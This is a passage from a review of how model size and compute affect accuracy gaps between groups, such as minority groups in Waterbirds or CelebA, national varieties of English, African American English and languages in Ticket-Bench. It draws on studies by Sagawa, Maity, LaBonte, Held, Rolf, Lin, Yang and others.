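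|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1% | Keeps improving after the model fits all training data |
| CelebA | Subsetting | 74.1% | Keeps improving after the model fits all training data |
| CivilComments | Mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6% | Improves, then declines slightly once the model fits all training data |
| MultiNLI | None needed | | Improves strongly, and no model fits all training data |

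Suitable balancing raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12% among models that fit all their training data and up to 40% among models that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did about as well as smaller ones or worse, and the declines were steepest on CivilComments. Average training accuracy rose with size in every case, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the difference.

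LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments, adding class balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit from size much larger. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but accuracy still didn't improve with size. ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on CelebA, so the type of network matters too.

Balancing the classes didn't remove the differences between groups. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's examples spread out in the numbers that the fine-tuned networks compute just before giving an answer. Within nearly every class, the smaller group spread more widely along its main direction than the larger group did. Widely spread examples are harder to keep on the correct side of the boundary between classes. The class with the largest difference in spread usually also had the largest difference in accuracy, but this correlation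 doesn't show that the spread causes the errors.

### A theory in which size helps

Sagawa and colleagues had proved that large models can fail small groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyzed a different setting and reached the opposite result. Their task is regression, which means predicting a number, and the two groups follow different rules:

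minority: y = β₀·x + noise

majority: y = β₁·x + noise

The inputs x have the same distribution in both groups, so a model can't use x to identify an example's group. The angle between β₀ and β₁ measures how much the groups conflict. At 0° one rule can fit both groups, and at 180° the same input has opposite correct answers in the two groups. The model computes N random features of x and fits a weight to each using ERM. When N exceeds the number of training examples n, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the analysis uses the set with the smallest norm.

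Maity and colleagues proved an exact formula for the minority's error when the numbers of inputs, features and examples all grow large together. The error splits into a variance term, caused by noise in the training data, and a bias term, which includes the error from fitting two groups with one model. Their conclusion that size helps is based on plots of these terms, not a proof. Both terms fell or stayed level as N/n rose above 1, for every angle and majority share they tried.

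Three assumptions separate this setting from the one in which size did harm:

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Maity and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the two groups | The same rule works for both | Each group has its own |
| Misleading clue in the input | Yes | No |
| Task and training | Classification, reweighted | Regression, ERM |

The favorable result is also sensitive to the setup. Maity and colleagues found that minority error rose with model size in a plain linear model with little noise. When they switched to classification, larger models helped the minority if the angle between the groups' rules was less than 90° and harmed it if the angle was greater. The majority's error fell in both cases.

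Even where size helps, the minority's error can stay high. Suppose two groups have opposite rules of length 1, and the majority makes up 80% of the data. With unlimited data and model size, ERM converges to the average of the two rules, weighted by group size. The mean squared error is then 0.16 for the majority and 2.56 for the minority. Always predicting zero would give the minority an error of 1. More parameters cannot fix this, because the model cannot identify the group and so its predictions are closer to the majority's rule on every input.

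Dysarthric speech has some of this conflict, but a recording also contains clues about the speaker, such as slow or strained speech, that a large model could use to interpret an ambiguous sound. Maity and colleagues describe identical inputs as the worst case for the minority because they contain no such clues.

### How the results fit together

The disagreement about whether size hurts comes largely from comparing different training methods:

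| Study | Training objective | Pretrained? | Balance | Worst group as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted by group | CelebA no; Waterbirds, fixed features | Group weights | Worse once models fit all the data |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM on a subset | CelebA no; Waterbirds, fixed features | Equal groups | Better |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | No | None | Flat |
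| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Yes | None | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| LaBonte and colleagues | ERM | Yes | None, or unsuitable class balancing | Flat or worse |
| LaBonte and colleagues | ERM | Yes | Suitable class balancing | Generally better |
| Maity and colleagues | ERM, regression theory | No | None | Better or flat |

Size helped most reliably when models started with good features and the misleading clue wasn't too useful for fitting the training data. The evidence that size helps is weakest for fine-tuning on unbalanced data, where Pham and colleagues saw improvement or no change, but LaBonte and colleagues sometimes saw a decline. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and LaBonte and colleagues also included the CivilComments dataset, where the declines were worst.

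A newer model can also do better without being much larger. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), DeBERTa-v3-base had much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than BERT, most likely because of improvements other than size.

Known labeling errors add some uncertainty to the Waterbirds results. *MaskTune* (2022) reported that some landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because their species names are similar, and released a corrected version. LaBonte and colleagues knew of the errors but used the original labels, as most researchers do. A model that correctly recognizes one of these landbirds in a forest is marked wrong, which counts against the waterbirds-on-land group. The errors also make the bird a less reliable guide to the label during training, so a model that classifies by the bird has more exceptions to memorize. Comparisons between sizes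 can still be informative because the wrong labels are the same for every model, but the worst-group error itself may be too high.

### Better results and wider gaps

Maity and colleagues concluded that large models are unlikely to magnify disparities between groups. Their result doesn't establish this, because it covers only the minority's error. The minority can improve and still fall further behind if the majority's error drops faster.

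Vision-language models, which take both images and text, show how the choice of measure affects the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports their accuracy on Waterbirds pictures whose background fits the bird and on pictures whose background doesn't. The error rates and gaps below follow from those accuracies:

| Model | Error, misleading background | Error, helpful background | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
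|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion parameters | 46% | 28% | 18 points | 1.6 |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion | 15% | 2% | 13 points | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 36% | 4% | 32 points | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 25% | 2% | 23 points | 12.5 |

Both larger models made fewer errors on the hard pictures, and the absolute gap shrank. But the relative gap grew, because errors on the easy pictures nearly disappeared. (The accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so ratios with a 2% error in them are approximate.)

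In other tests, the absolute gap widened too. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested open vision-language models on five image datasets and divided each by one attribute, such as gender, race or background. These are the averages for the smallest and largest versions in four families:

| Model family | Parameters | Worst-group accuracy | Absolute gap |
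|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 to 34 billion | 66.1% to 66.9% | 3.9 to 7.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 to 72 billion | 75.7% to 76.3% | 2.9 to 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 to 27 billion | 61.6% to 74.4% | 10.5 to 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 to 90 billion | 69.3% to 70.5% | 10.1 to 11.1 points |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all four families, but the gap widened in three of them. For LLaVA, the better-served groups gained about 4.2 points and the worse-served groups 0.8. These are averages, and accuracy fell on some questions. LLaVA's accuracy at judging whether people in CelebA had wavy hair fell from 46.8% to 32.7% for the worse-served gender, where guessing would give 50%. The middle-sized Qwen model did worse on average than either the smaller or the larger one. Tan and colleagues found that switching to another model family usually improved fairness more than choosing a larger model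 from the same family.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models choose which of several descriptions best fits a picture, without fine-tuning for the task. The tests used CelebA and UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object can be misleading. For instance, a pickup truck, which UrbanCars treats as a country car, may appear on a city street next to a traffic light.

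In 26 comparisons, only the size of the image network changed. On average, larger networks gained 2.6 points on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, but lost 0.6 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars average is a poor guide to any one model, since worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. In one series, it went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the network grew. A model that isn't fine-tuned may favor one answer, which would lower its worst-group accuracy even if the background didn't affect its answers.

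Across the 194 models, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on pictures where both clues were helpful, but only 0.16 where both were misleading. The amount of training data had a correlation of about 0.53 with accuracy in both cases. Sarridis and colleagues also credit data curation with a 25-point advantage on UrbanCars, but that figure compares averages over different models, so other design choices may explain part of it.

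Tan and colleagues warn that backgrounds may be an easier problem than differences between social groups. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but few did on datasets of people. DollarStreet, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes in 54 countries, is closer to the experience of real users. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 vision models on it in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* As models got better at ImageNet, accuracy rose for both European and African homes, but almost twice as fast for the European ones.

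The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model that recognizes almost nothing can't have a large gap. Among more capable models, the gap varied less. ResNets averaged 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model, a much larger vision-language system, had a gap of 17. Neither larger models nor more training data reliably reduced the gap, though the measurements were too noisy to show a firm trend. On GeoDE, another worldwide collection of household objects, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions. A DINOv2 model with only 86 million parameters had the smallest gap there, 2.5 points. Richards and colleagues took this as a sign that carefully selected training data could help where size had not.

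## Language models trained at many sizes to measure gaps between groups

Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of scale. That requires training a series of models that differ as little as possible in other respects. Held and colleagues trained 255 such language models and tracked how performance gaps between academic subjects, and between national varieties of English, changed with compute. The gaps between subjects narrowed, while some varieties of English fell further behind.

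Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) drew on previous findings and social science to warn that overall scaling laws can hide such gaps.

### Trading model size against data

Held and colleagues trained 85 models on each of three collections of text. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed material, including a lot of academic and legal writing. DCLM Baseline is filtered web text. Nemotron-CC combines web text with machine-written paraphrases. All the models share one network design, and their training settings follow fixed rules.

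Held and colleagues set seven compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 10¹⁹ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on about 1.7 billion. For each budget, they found the intermediate model size with the lowest loss, and they fitted their scaling laws to these best models only. "Scale" in their main results therefore means compute, with model size and data growing together.

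### The ratio of two power laws

Suppose a baseline group and a smaller group each follow the power law given earlier, E(F) = αF^(−β), with their own α and β. Dividing the smaller group's error by the baseline's gives the relative scaling law:

G(F) = (α_group / α_base) F^(β_base − β_group) = γF^(Δβ)

G is the relative gap. The constant γ sets its overall level, and Δβ sets how it changes with scale. Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the group's. If the group starts with the higher error, the relative gap narrows when Δβ is negative, stays the same when it is zero and widens when it is positive.

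Δβ is a small difference between two fitted numbers, so its sign can easily be due to chance. Held and colleagues interpret it only when it passes a significance test based on refitting the scaling law to random resamples of the data.

For example, in their results for the Nemotron models, the loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose a hundredfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. These numbers give β values of about 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities, so Δβ is about −0.048. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03.

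Under the same power law, however, another tenfold increase in compute would put the humanities about 8% ahead of science, and the lead would keep growing. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee convergence beyond the range that Held and colleagues measured.

### Academic subjects drew closer

The questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Held and colleagues used STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as the baseline and grouped the other subjects into humanities, social sciences, and a miscellaneous category that includes health and business.

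| Training text | Subject | Behind STEM at 10¹⁸ | Behind STEM at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | Humanities | 29% | Within 5% |
| | Social sciences | 16% | Within 5% |
| | Miscellaneous | 19% | Within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | Humanities | 21% | 12% |
| | Social sciences | 8% | 2% |
| | Miscellaneous | 4% | Level |
| Nemotron-CC | Humanities | 21% | 4% |
| | Social sciences | 9% | Level |
| | Miscellaneous | 8% | Level |

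Every gap shrank, on all three collections. Only the humanities on DCLM Baseline still had a large one at the end.

It is less clear what the models had learned. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers has a loss of about 1.39. Both Nemotron losses were still above that level at 10²⁰ operations. On that assumption, much of the convergence happened while the models were learning to handle the question format, before they knew much law or physics. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the DCLM models, describes them as too weak to establish reliably how loss relates to accuracy on its own tasks.

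Format affects the measurements. Held and colleagues tried three ways of asking and scoring the same questions. Compute explained 28% of the variation in loss with the standard format, which scores only the answer's letter, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. They used the letter-and-text format, which barely reduced accuracy.

### Some varieties of English fell behind

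For language, Held and colleagues used the International Corpus of English (ICE), a set of matched national samples. Each sample has about a million words, in 500 texts of roughly 2,000 words, from people with at least a high-school education. The spoken part of the American sample is not available, so they compared only the written texts. They tested US English against ten other varieties, from Canada, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Jamaica, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago.

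This test scores the models on how well they predict each text piece by piece, not on how well they answer questions. The score is in bits per byte, and each extra bit means that the model gave the actual text half as much probability. Suppose a model scores 0.8 bits per byte on US English and a typical word takes up six bytes. If its score on another variety is 5% higher, that adds 0.24 bits per word, which means that the model gives each word about 15% less probability on average.

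These results use the opposite sign convention from Δβ. Held and colleagues report the change in a variety's standing relative to US English, so **a positive number means the variety is catching up**.

| Variety | Change relative to US English per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | +0.3 to +0.5% |
| Singapore | 0 to +0.1% |
| Nigeria | −0.3 to −0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | −0.5 to −0.9% |

The ranges cover the three training collections. Prediction improved for every variety, including those that fell behind. The shifts are slow. Falling behind by 0.8% per tenfold increase in scale corresponds to a Δβ of about 0.0035, less than a tenth the size of the humanities figure above.

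Varieties with more English speakers online had better slopes. The correlation was 0.82 on CommonPile and DCLM and 0.84 on Nemotron, and each tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a slope 0.3 to 0.4 points better. The number of speakers had no clear relationship with the level of each curve, so a test at one model size could miss the connection.

The correlation of 0.82 is based on only ten varieties, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. Repeating the calculation on three collections adds little evidence, because the varieties and speaker counts are the same each time. The speaker counts date from when the ICE samples were collected, and are a proxy for the amount of text from each country in the training data. Besides its large online population, Canada has the advantage that its written English is very close to American English.

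Some of the detailed results are inconsistent. On CommonPile, Held and colleagues report that Singapore overtakes Nigeria at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations and leads by about three points at 10²⁰. But with the slopes they report, a three-point lead would take more than a thousandfold increase in compute to build, and compute less than doubles between those two points.

### Text that no model can predict

A widening ratio has another possible cause. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the scaling law with a floor for this reason:

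L(C) = L∞ + AC^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute C goes into training. Held and colleagues leave the floor out.

Suppose the floor is 0.50 bits per byte for one variety and 0.55 for another, perhaps because the second sample has more unusual names. A small model's loss is 0.50 above the floor on both, and a larger model's is 0.25 above it on both. The loss on the second variety is then 5% higher than on the first with the small model (1.05 against 1.00) and 6.7% higher with the larger one (0.80 against 0.75), even though the larger model improved by the same amount on both.

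Differences in floors are unlikely to fully explain the slopes. Singapore and Nigeria started within one point of each other on CommonPile, so a simple difference in floors would have given them similar slopes. But the slopes are so small that even a modest difference in floors could account for part of one.

### Growing the model or adding text

Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. When they enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, performance on other varieties of English changed relative to US English much as in the main results. When they added text and kept the model size fixed, performance on all varieties improved together and the relative gaps barely changed.

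They conclude that model size drives the shifts. The evidence for the second half of that comparison, which held model size fixed, is thin because the model had only 40 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the largest BERT in the experiments above. At 10 billion tokens, a model that size has been trained on 250 tokens per parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls such a model capacity-limited, meaning that it can learn little from more data. A model with spare capacity might have responded differently.

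The paper is also inconsistent about the fixed amount of data in the first half. The text gives 10 billion tokens, while a figure caption gives about 500 million. For a model with a billion parameters, that means either ten tokens per parameter or about half a token.

Even so, the result fits the competition for capacity that Huang and colleagues described, in which extra capacity goes first to whatever is most valuable across the whole training set. It also suggests that a model doesn't necessarily learn the same things from two texts with the same meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that, in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, an African American English text and its standard English equivalent produced less similar parameter updates than two unrelated standard English texts did.

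"Adding text" in this experiment meant adding more of the same mixture, which is different from adding Nigerian writing in particular. If Nigerian writing made up a thousandth of the data before, it still did afterward.

### A group's own data and everyone's data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that keeps the two kinds of data apart. For a group g with n_g of the n training examples:

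error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own data, such as how a particular speech disorder changes a consonant, and it shrinks only as that data grows. The second covers what the groups have in common, such as vocabulary, and shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data is added. If the groups have nothing in common, τ_g is zero, and if group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ_g is zero.

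In this invented example, σ² is 1, τ² is 20, both exponents are 0.5 and the floor is zero. Two groups, a majority and a small group, together supply all the examples.

| Small group's examples | All examples | Error from own-data term | Error from shared term | Small group's error | Majority's error | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 2% | 12% | 2.1% | 5.7 |
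| 100 | 100,000,000 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.21% | 49 |
| 400 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 2% | 7% | 2.1% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% | 1.4 |

The first 990,000 extra examples from other people cut the small group's error from 30% to 12%. The next 99 million cut it by less than two percentage points, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the term that depends on the group's own data. At that stage, 300 examples from the group reduce its error more than 99 million from everyone else.

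The group's own data become the main limit when the first term exceeds the second. With these numbers, that happens when fewer than one in 400 examples come from the group. If the group's share stays fixed while the dataset grows, as in the first and last rows, the relative gap doesn't change. Held and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added more of the same text to their small model.

The equal exponents matter because if p is smaller than q, the group's own term falls more slowly than the shared one and eventually becomes the larger of the two, even for a group whose share never changes. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found p smaller than q for every group in the three non-image datasets, which contained book reviews, online course records and census data.

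How much one group's data helped another also varied a lot. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the fitted shared term was almost zero, so pictures of cars barely helped with birds and horses. For book reviews, the shared term was substantial for both genres. For skin lesions, pictures from patients aged 55 and over seemed to help with younger patients, but not the other way around. Dialects and disordered speech presumably behave more like the book reviews, though these five datasets don't establish that.

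Held and colleagues see their correlation between slopes and online speakers as support for Rolf and colleagues, but the connection is looser than that suggests. In the formula, a smaller share of the data raises a group's error without changing either exponent. It slows the group's improvement only when p is smaller than q, because more of the group's error then comes from the term that falls more slowly. The formula also has no term for model size, the variable that shifted the results for varieties of English.

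### How much of the data a small group should get

If σ and the exponents are the same for every group, the formula implies that the dataset that minimizes *average* error gives small groups more than their share of the population. Each group's best share of the dataset is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With two groups and p = 0.5, a group with 1% of the population should supply about 4.5% of the examples.

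The reason is diminishing returns. The thousandth recording from a rare group improves accuracy for that group more than the millionth from a common group does for the common one, by enough to offset the rare group's small weight in the average. In this case, a developer who cares only about average accuracy still has a reason to collect more data from small groups, such as recordings of atypical speech.

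Working out the best share for a real dataset is harder. Rolf and colleagues simulated the task with reviews of history and fantasy books. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, fitted the formula to it, and used the result to choose the mix of genres for a new dataset that would minimize the error for the worse-served genre. On average, that error was lower with this mix than with an equal split or the natural proportions, and the overall error was no higher.

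But the recommendations varied widely from one pilot sample to the next. The recommended share for one genre was always below about 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, but it ranged from almost nothing to 82% for one of 40,000, only eight times the size of the pilot. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking their fitted values literally, since many different combinations of values fit the same measurements.

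### Opinions in rarely mentioned countries

Ziems and colleagues used the 85 DCLM models to study a different kind of group difference. They tested how well each model can predict answers to the World Values Survey, in 17 countries and territories, from people of a given country, age, sex, education and so on. They compared the predicted and real distributions of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

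In the controlled series, predictions improved with compute for every country. The researchers then tested 35 openly available models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and compared each model's survey predictions with its results on general benchmarks. Benchmark results explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian answers, compared with 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

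Ziems and colleagues connect this to the training data. In a sample of a billion tokens from DCLM, they counted 27,107 mentions of ten large Canadian cities and 761 mentions of ten cities in Myanmar. Among the countries they counted, those with more mentions tended to show a closer link between general ability and survey predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

A model's results for a group can improve quickly with compute even when they are only weakly linked to benchmark scores. For Myanmar, compute explained about 90% of the variation in divergence in the controlled series, and the trend was steep. Both can be true if developers of different model families raise their benchmark scores in ways that do little for Myanmar, such as adding mathematics or code. In that case, a developer who checks only the benchmarks would learn little about users there.

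In the same work, general ability had almost no relationship with how well the 35 models predicted choices in a psychological experiment on people with amnesia. Ziems and colleagues suggest that unusual populations may be a challenge for scaling. However, in an experiment on people with schizophrenia, general ability explained 47% of the variation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

### Extending the trend to frontier models

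A budget of 10²⁰ operations is tiny by current standards. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives 10²⁵ as the budget of a modern pretraining run, which is five tenfold steps further. It is tempting to extend the lines. Suppose a variety is 5% behind US English at 10²⁰ operations and loses another 0.8 points per tenfold:

5 + 6 × 0.8 = 9.8

After six more tenfold increases in compute, to 10²⁶ operations, it would be about 10% behind. Using the earlier bits-per-byte figures, the model would give each word about 28% less probability than its American counterpart, up from 15%.

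That number is only an illustration. It comes from extending a line fitted over two tenfold steps across six more, and the slope depends on the training text. With Nigeria's shallowest slope, 0.3 points, the same variety would be 6.8% behind.

Long extrapolations sometimes work. Ziems and colleagues report that Held later predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2% from runs at least 300 times smaller. But forecasting a gap requires predicting two losses. If one prediction were 0.2% too high and the other 0.2% too low, the error in the gap would be about 0.4 points, as much as the gap for some varieties changes with a tenfold increase in scale.

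In the follow-up, Ziems and colleagues estimate that Myanmar's divergence, 0.48 in the best available model, would approach zero with 83 times as much compute. Extending the same straight line a little further gives a negative divergence, which is impossible. The curve must therefore flatten somewhere, but nothing in the fitted range indicates where.

The models that people use have also gone through post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training and data selection weaken the link between pretraining compute and the finished model's performance. Post-training and data selection could narrow or widen a dialect gap, and finding out which requires testing finished chat models.

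Predicting someone's writing is different from being useful to them. A model may predict a Sri Lankan newspaper article slightly less well and still summarize it perfectly. Held and colleagues acknowledge that how this kind of loss relates to usefulness is poorly understood. The ICE texts also come from relatively educated people writing fairly standard English, so the gaps could be larger for people whose everyday language is further from the standard.

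Held and colleagues left open whether adding data from a lagging group could reverse its slope. *DiaLLM* (2026) comes close to testing this. It describes further pretraining of three open models on ICE texts from 18 varieties of English, but with only one size from each model family (4 or 8 billion parameters), so it can't measure a slope, which requires several sizes.

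## Dialects, languages and countries in large general-purpose models

Chat assistant users care more about whether the model answers correctly than about how well it predicts their dialect. Researchers can test whether answers are equally accurate across groups by asking a finished model the same question in two dialects or languages. In most of these tests, larger models answer more questions correctly for every group, but the gap between groups shrinks in some model families and grows in others.

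### The same question in two kinds of English

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, which by their count has about 33 million speakers worldwide. They took 1,216 questions from seven public tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and hired 13 speakers of the dialect to rewrite them in their own words without changing the answers. Annotators with a computer science background rewrote the programming questions. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that the rewrites kept every number and condition.

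The experiments ran from September to December 2024, on models that are now old. Except where noted, these results come from asking the question with no further instructions:

| Model | Correct, standard English | Correct, African American English | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 points |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 points |
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 points |
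| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 62.8% | 56.2% | 6.6 points |

GPT-4o's large gap came mostly from the 240 planning questions, which are about how long a set of tasks takes when some can run at the same time. It got 78.3% of them right in standard English and 31.2% in African American English. Instructing it to reason step by step raised the African American English score to 66.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the table. On the other 976 questions, the gap was about three points with either prompt. The same instruction widened GPT-4's gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

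Lin and colleagues concluded that a larger model is not in itself more robust to dialect. The two Llama 3 models support this. The larger model was about eight percentage points more accurate than the smaller one in African American English and 14 points more accurate in Standard English, so the gap between the dialects was wider. Speakers of African American English were still better off with the larger model. The smaller model's gap was tiny partly because it did poorly in both dialects, failing more than 90% of the planning questions in each.

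Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain the errors. When the researchers added typos to the standard English questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the dialect versions, the larger models they tested still did worse on the dialect. Some errors came from misread grammar. When a question told GPT-4o "you gon' write" a function and gave the function's name, GPT-4o treated this as a general remark, not an instruction to use that name. Models answered better when told to rephrase the question in standard English first, but still not as well as on the original questions, and the longer responses cost more.

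### A retest on newer models

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and a modified set of questions. The changes included removing duplicates, correcting the wording and requiring planning answers in seconds, which made those questions harder. The scores are therefore not comparable with those from 2024, but they do allow a comparison between sizes within a family. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller and larger versions did as follows:

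| Family | Size | Correct, African American English | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 to 27 billion | 59.7% to 65.1% | 4.2 to 1.6 points | 1.12 to 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 50.2% to 69.3% | 5.7 to 4.4 points | 1.13 to 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 to 27 billion | 79.6% to 87.9% | 1.5 to 4.4 points | 1.08 to 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mini to full (sizes not public) | 86.7% to 88.0% | 3.4 to 3.1 points | 1.34 to 1.35 |

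Dialect speakers got more correct answers from the larger model in all four families. The absolute gap shrank in three, including Llama, where the 2024 result had shown it growing. It grew only in Qwen, mostly because of the planning questions. Of those 225 questions, the smaller Qwen model got 13 more right in African American English than in standard English, while the larger one got 14 fewer. Since results can swing this much, a change of two or three points between model sizes is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

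Models showed less sign of progress in predicting the dialect. Yang measured this in nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All nine predicted the African American English questions less well than the standard versions, by an average of about 0.56 nats (natural-log units) per token, and the gap did not depend on model size. This means that, on average, a model gives each token of the dialect version a little over half the probability it gives each token of the standard one.

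One suspected cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. It may keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into three parts. When Yang made nine chat models read both dialects character by character, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The gap therefore comes at least partly from what the models have learned.

### Recognizing which English someone writes

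*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model must recognize someone's variety of English before it can serve them well. For example, a British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear. The researchers tested 17 models on nine national varieties. Native linguists approved rules for each variety's vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and language models applied the rules to invented American conversations. The tested models then had to name the variety or pick the reply that suited it.

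Accuracy rose with model size and then leveled off at around 70% for the best models. The size at which it leveled off is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models. Oh and colleagues used estimates of 20 billion parameters for Haiku, 175 billion for Sonnet and 2 trillion for Opus. If Opus is a tenth of that size, the flat part of the curve is much shorter.

When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the varieties of English with the most text, labeling Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. No model correctly identified as many as 40% of the Canadian conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 identified 33% and called 31% American. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, identified 15% and called 69% American.

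The gap with American English also narrowed most for Canadian English in the controlled training runs. Both results make sense if the two varieties are very similar, since a model can then predict Canadian text well without being able to distinguish it from American text. If a model mistakes a Canadian for an American, the user may notice little more than American spellings such as "color", but the same mistake could matter more to a speaker of Philippine English.

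Some of the improvement with size comes from small models guessing badly. Short conversations often fit several varieties, and the scoring accepts any of them, so a model that usually answers "British" does fairly well. Longer conversations usually fit only one, and small models were less accurate on them. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model below 8 billion parameters did worse than it would have by always answering "British".

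Training on relevant examples improved accuracy far more than increasing model size did. After fine-tuning on conversations from the same project, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the shortest conversations rose from about 30% to about 90%, higher than that of the largest models. The training and test conversations came from the same process, so the 90% figure overstates how well the model does on other text. On real text from the International Corpus of English, fine-tuning raised the share of passages it identified correctly from 38.9% to 58.3%.

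### One task in six languages

*Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on buying soccer tickets in English, Spanish, French, Italian, German and Portuguese. A typical request is for the cheapest game that a fan's team plays in a given city. The model has to look up the fan's balance and the schedule, then buy the right ticket. The researchers translated everything by hand and used local teams, cities and names. In 15% of the requests, no game qualifies and the model should buy nothing.

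Each model attempted 170 requests in each language, three times each. A request scores (c/3)³, where c is the number of successful attempts, so two successes score only 0.30. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each open family. The spread is the difference between the best and worst languages' scores, and the relative gap uses 100% minus the score as the error rate.

| Family | Parameters | Average score | Spread | Relative gap |
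|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20 to 120 billion | 25% to 72% | 17 to 9 points | 1.25 to 1.38 |
| Qwen3, mixture of experts | 30 to 235 billion | 33% to 88% | 14 to 6 points | 1.23 to 1.67 |
| Qwen3, dense | 4 to 32 billion | 23% to 52% | 7 to 16 points | 1.10 to 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 to 72 billion | 11% to 38% | 4 to 23 points | 1.05 to 1.44 |
| xLAM-2 | 3 to 32 billion | 6% to 26% | 8 to 10 points | 1.09 to 1.14 |

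(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses them all.)

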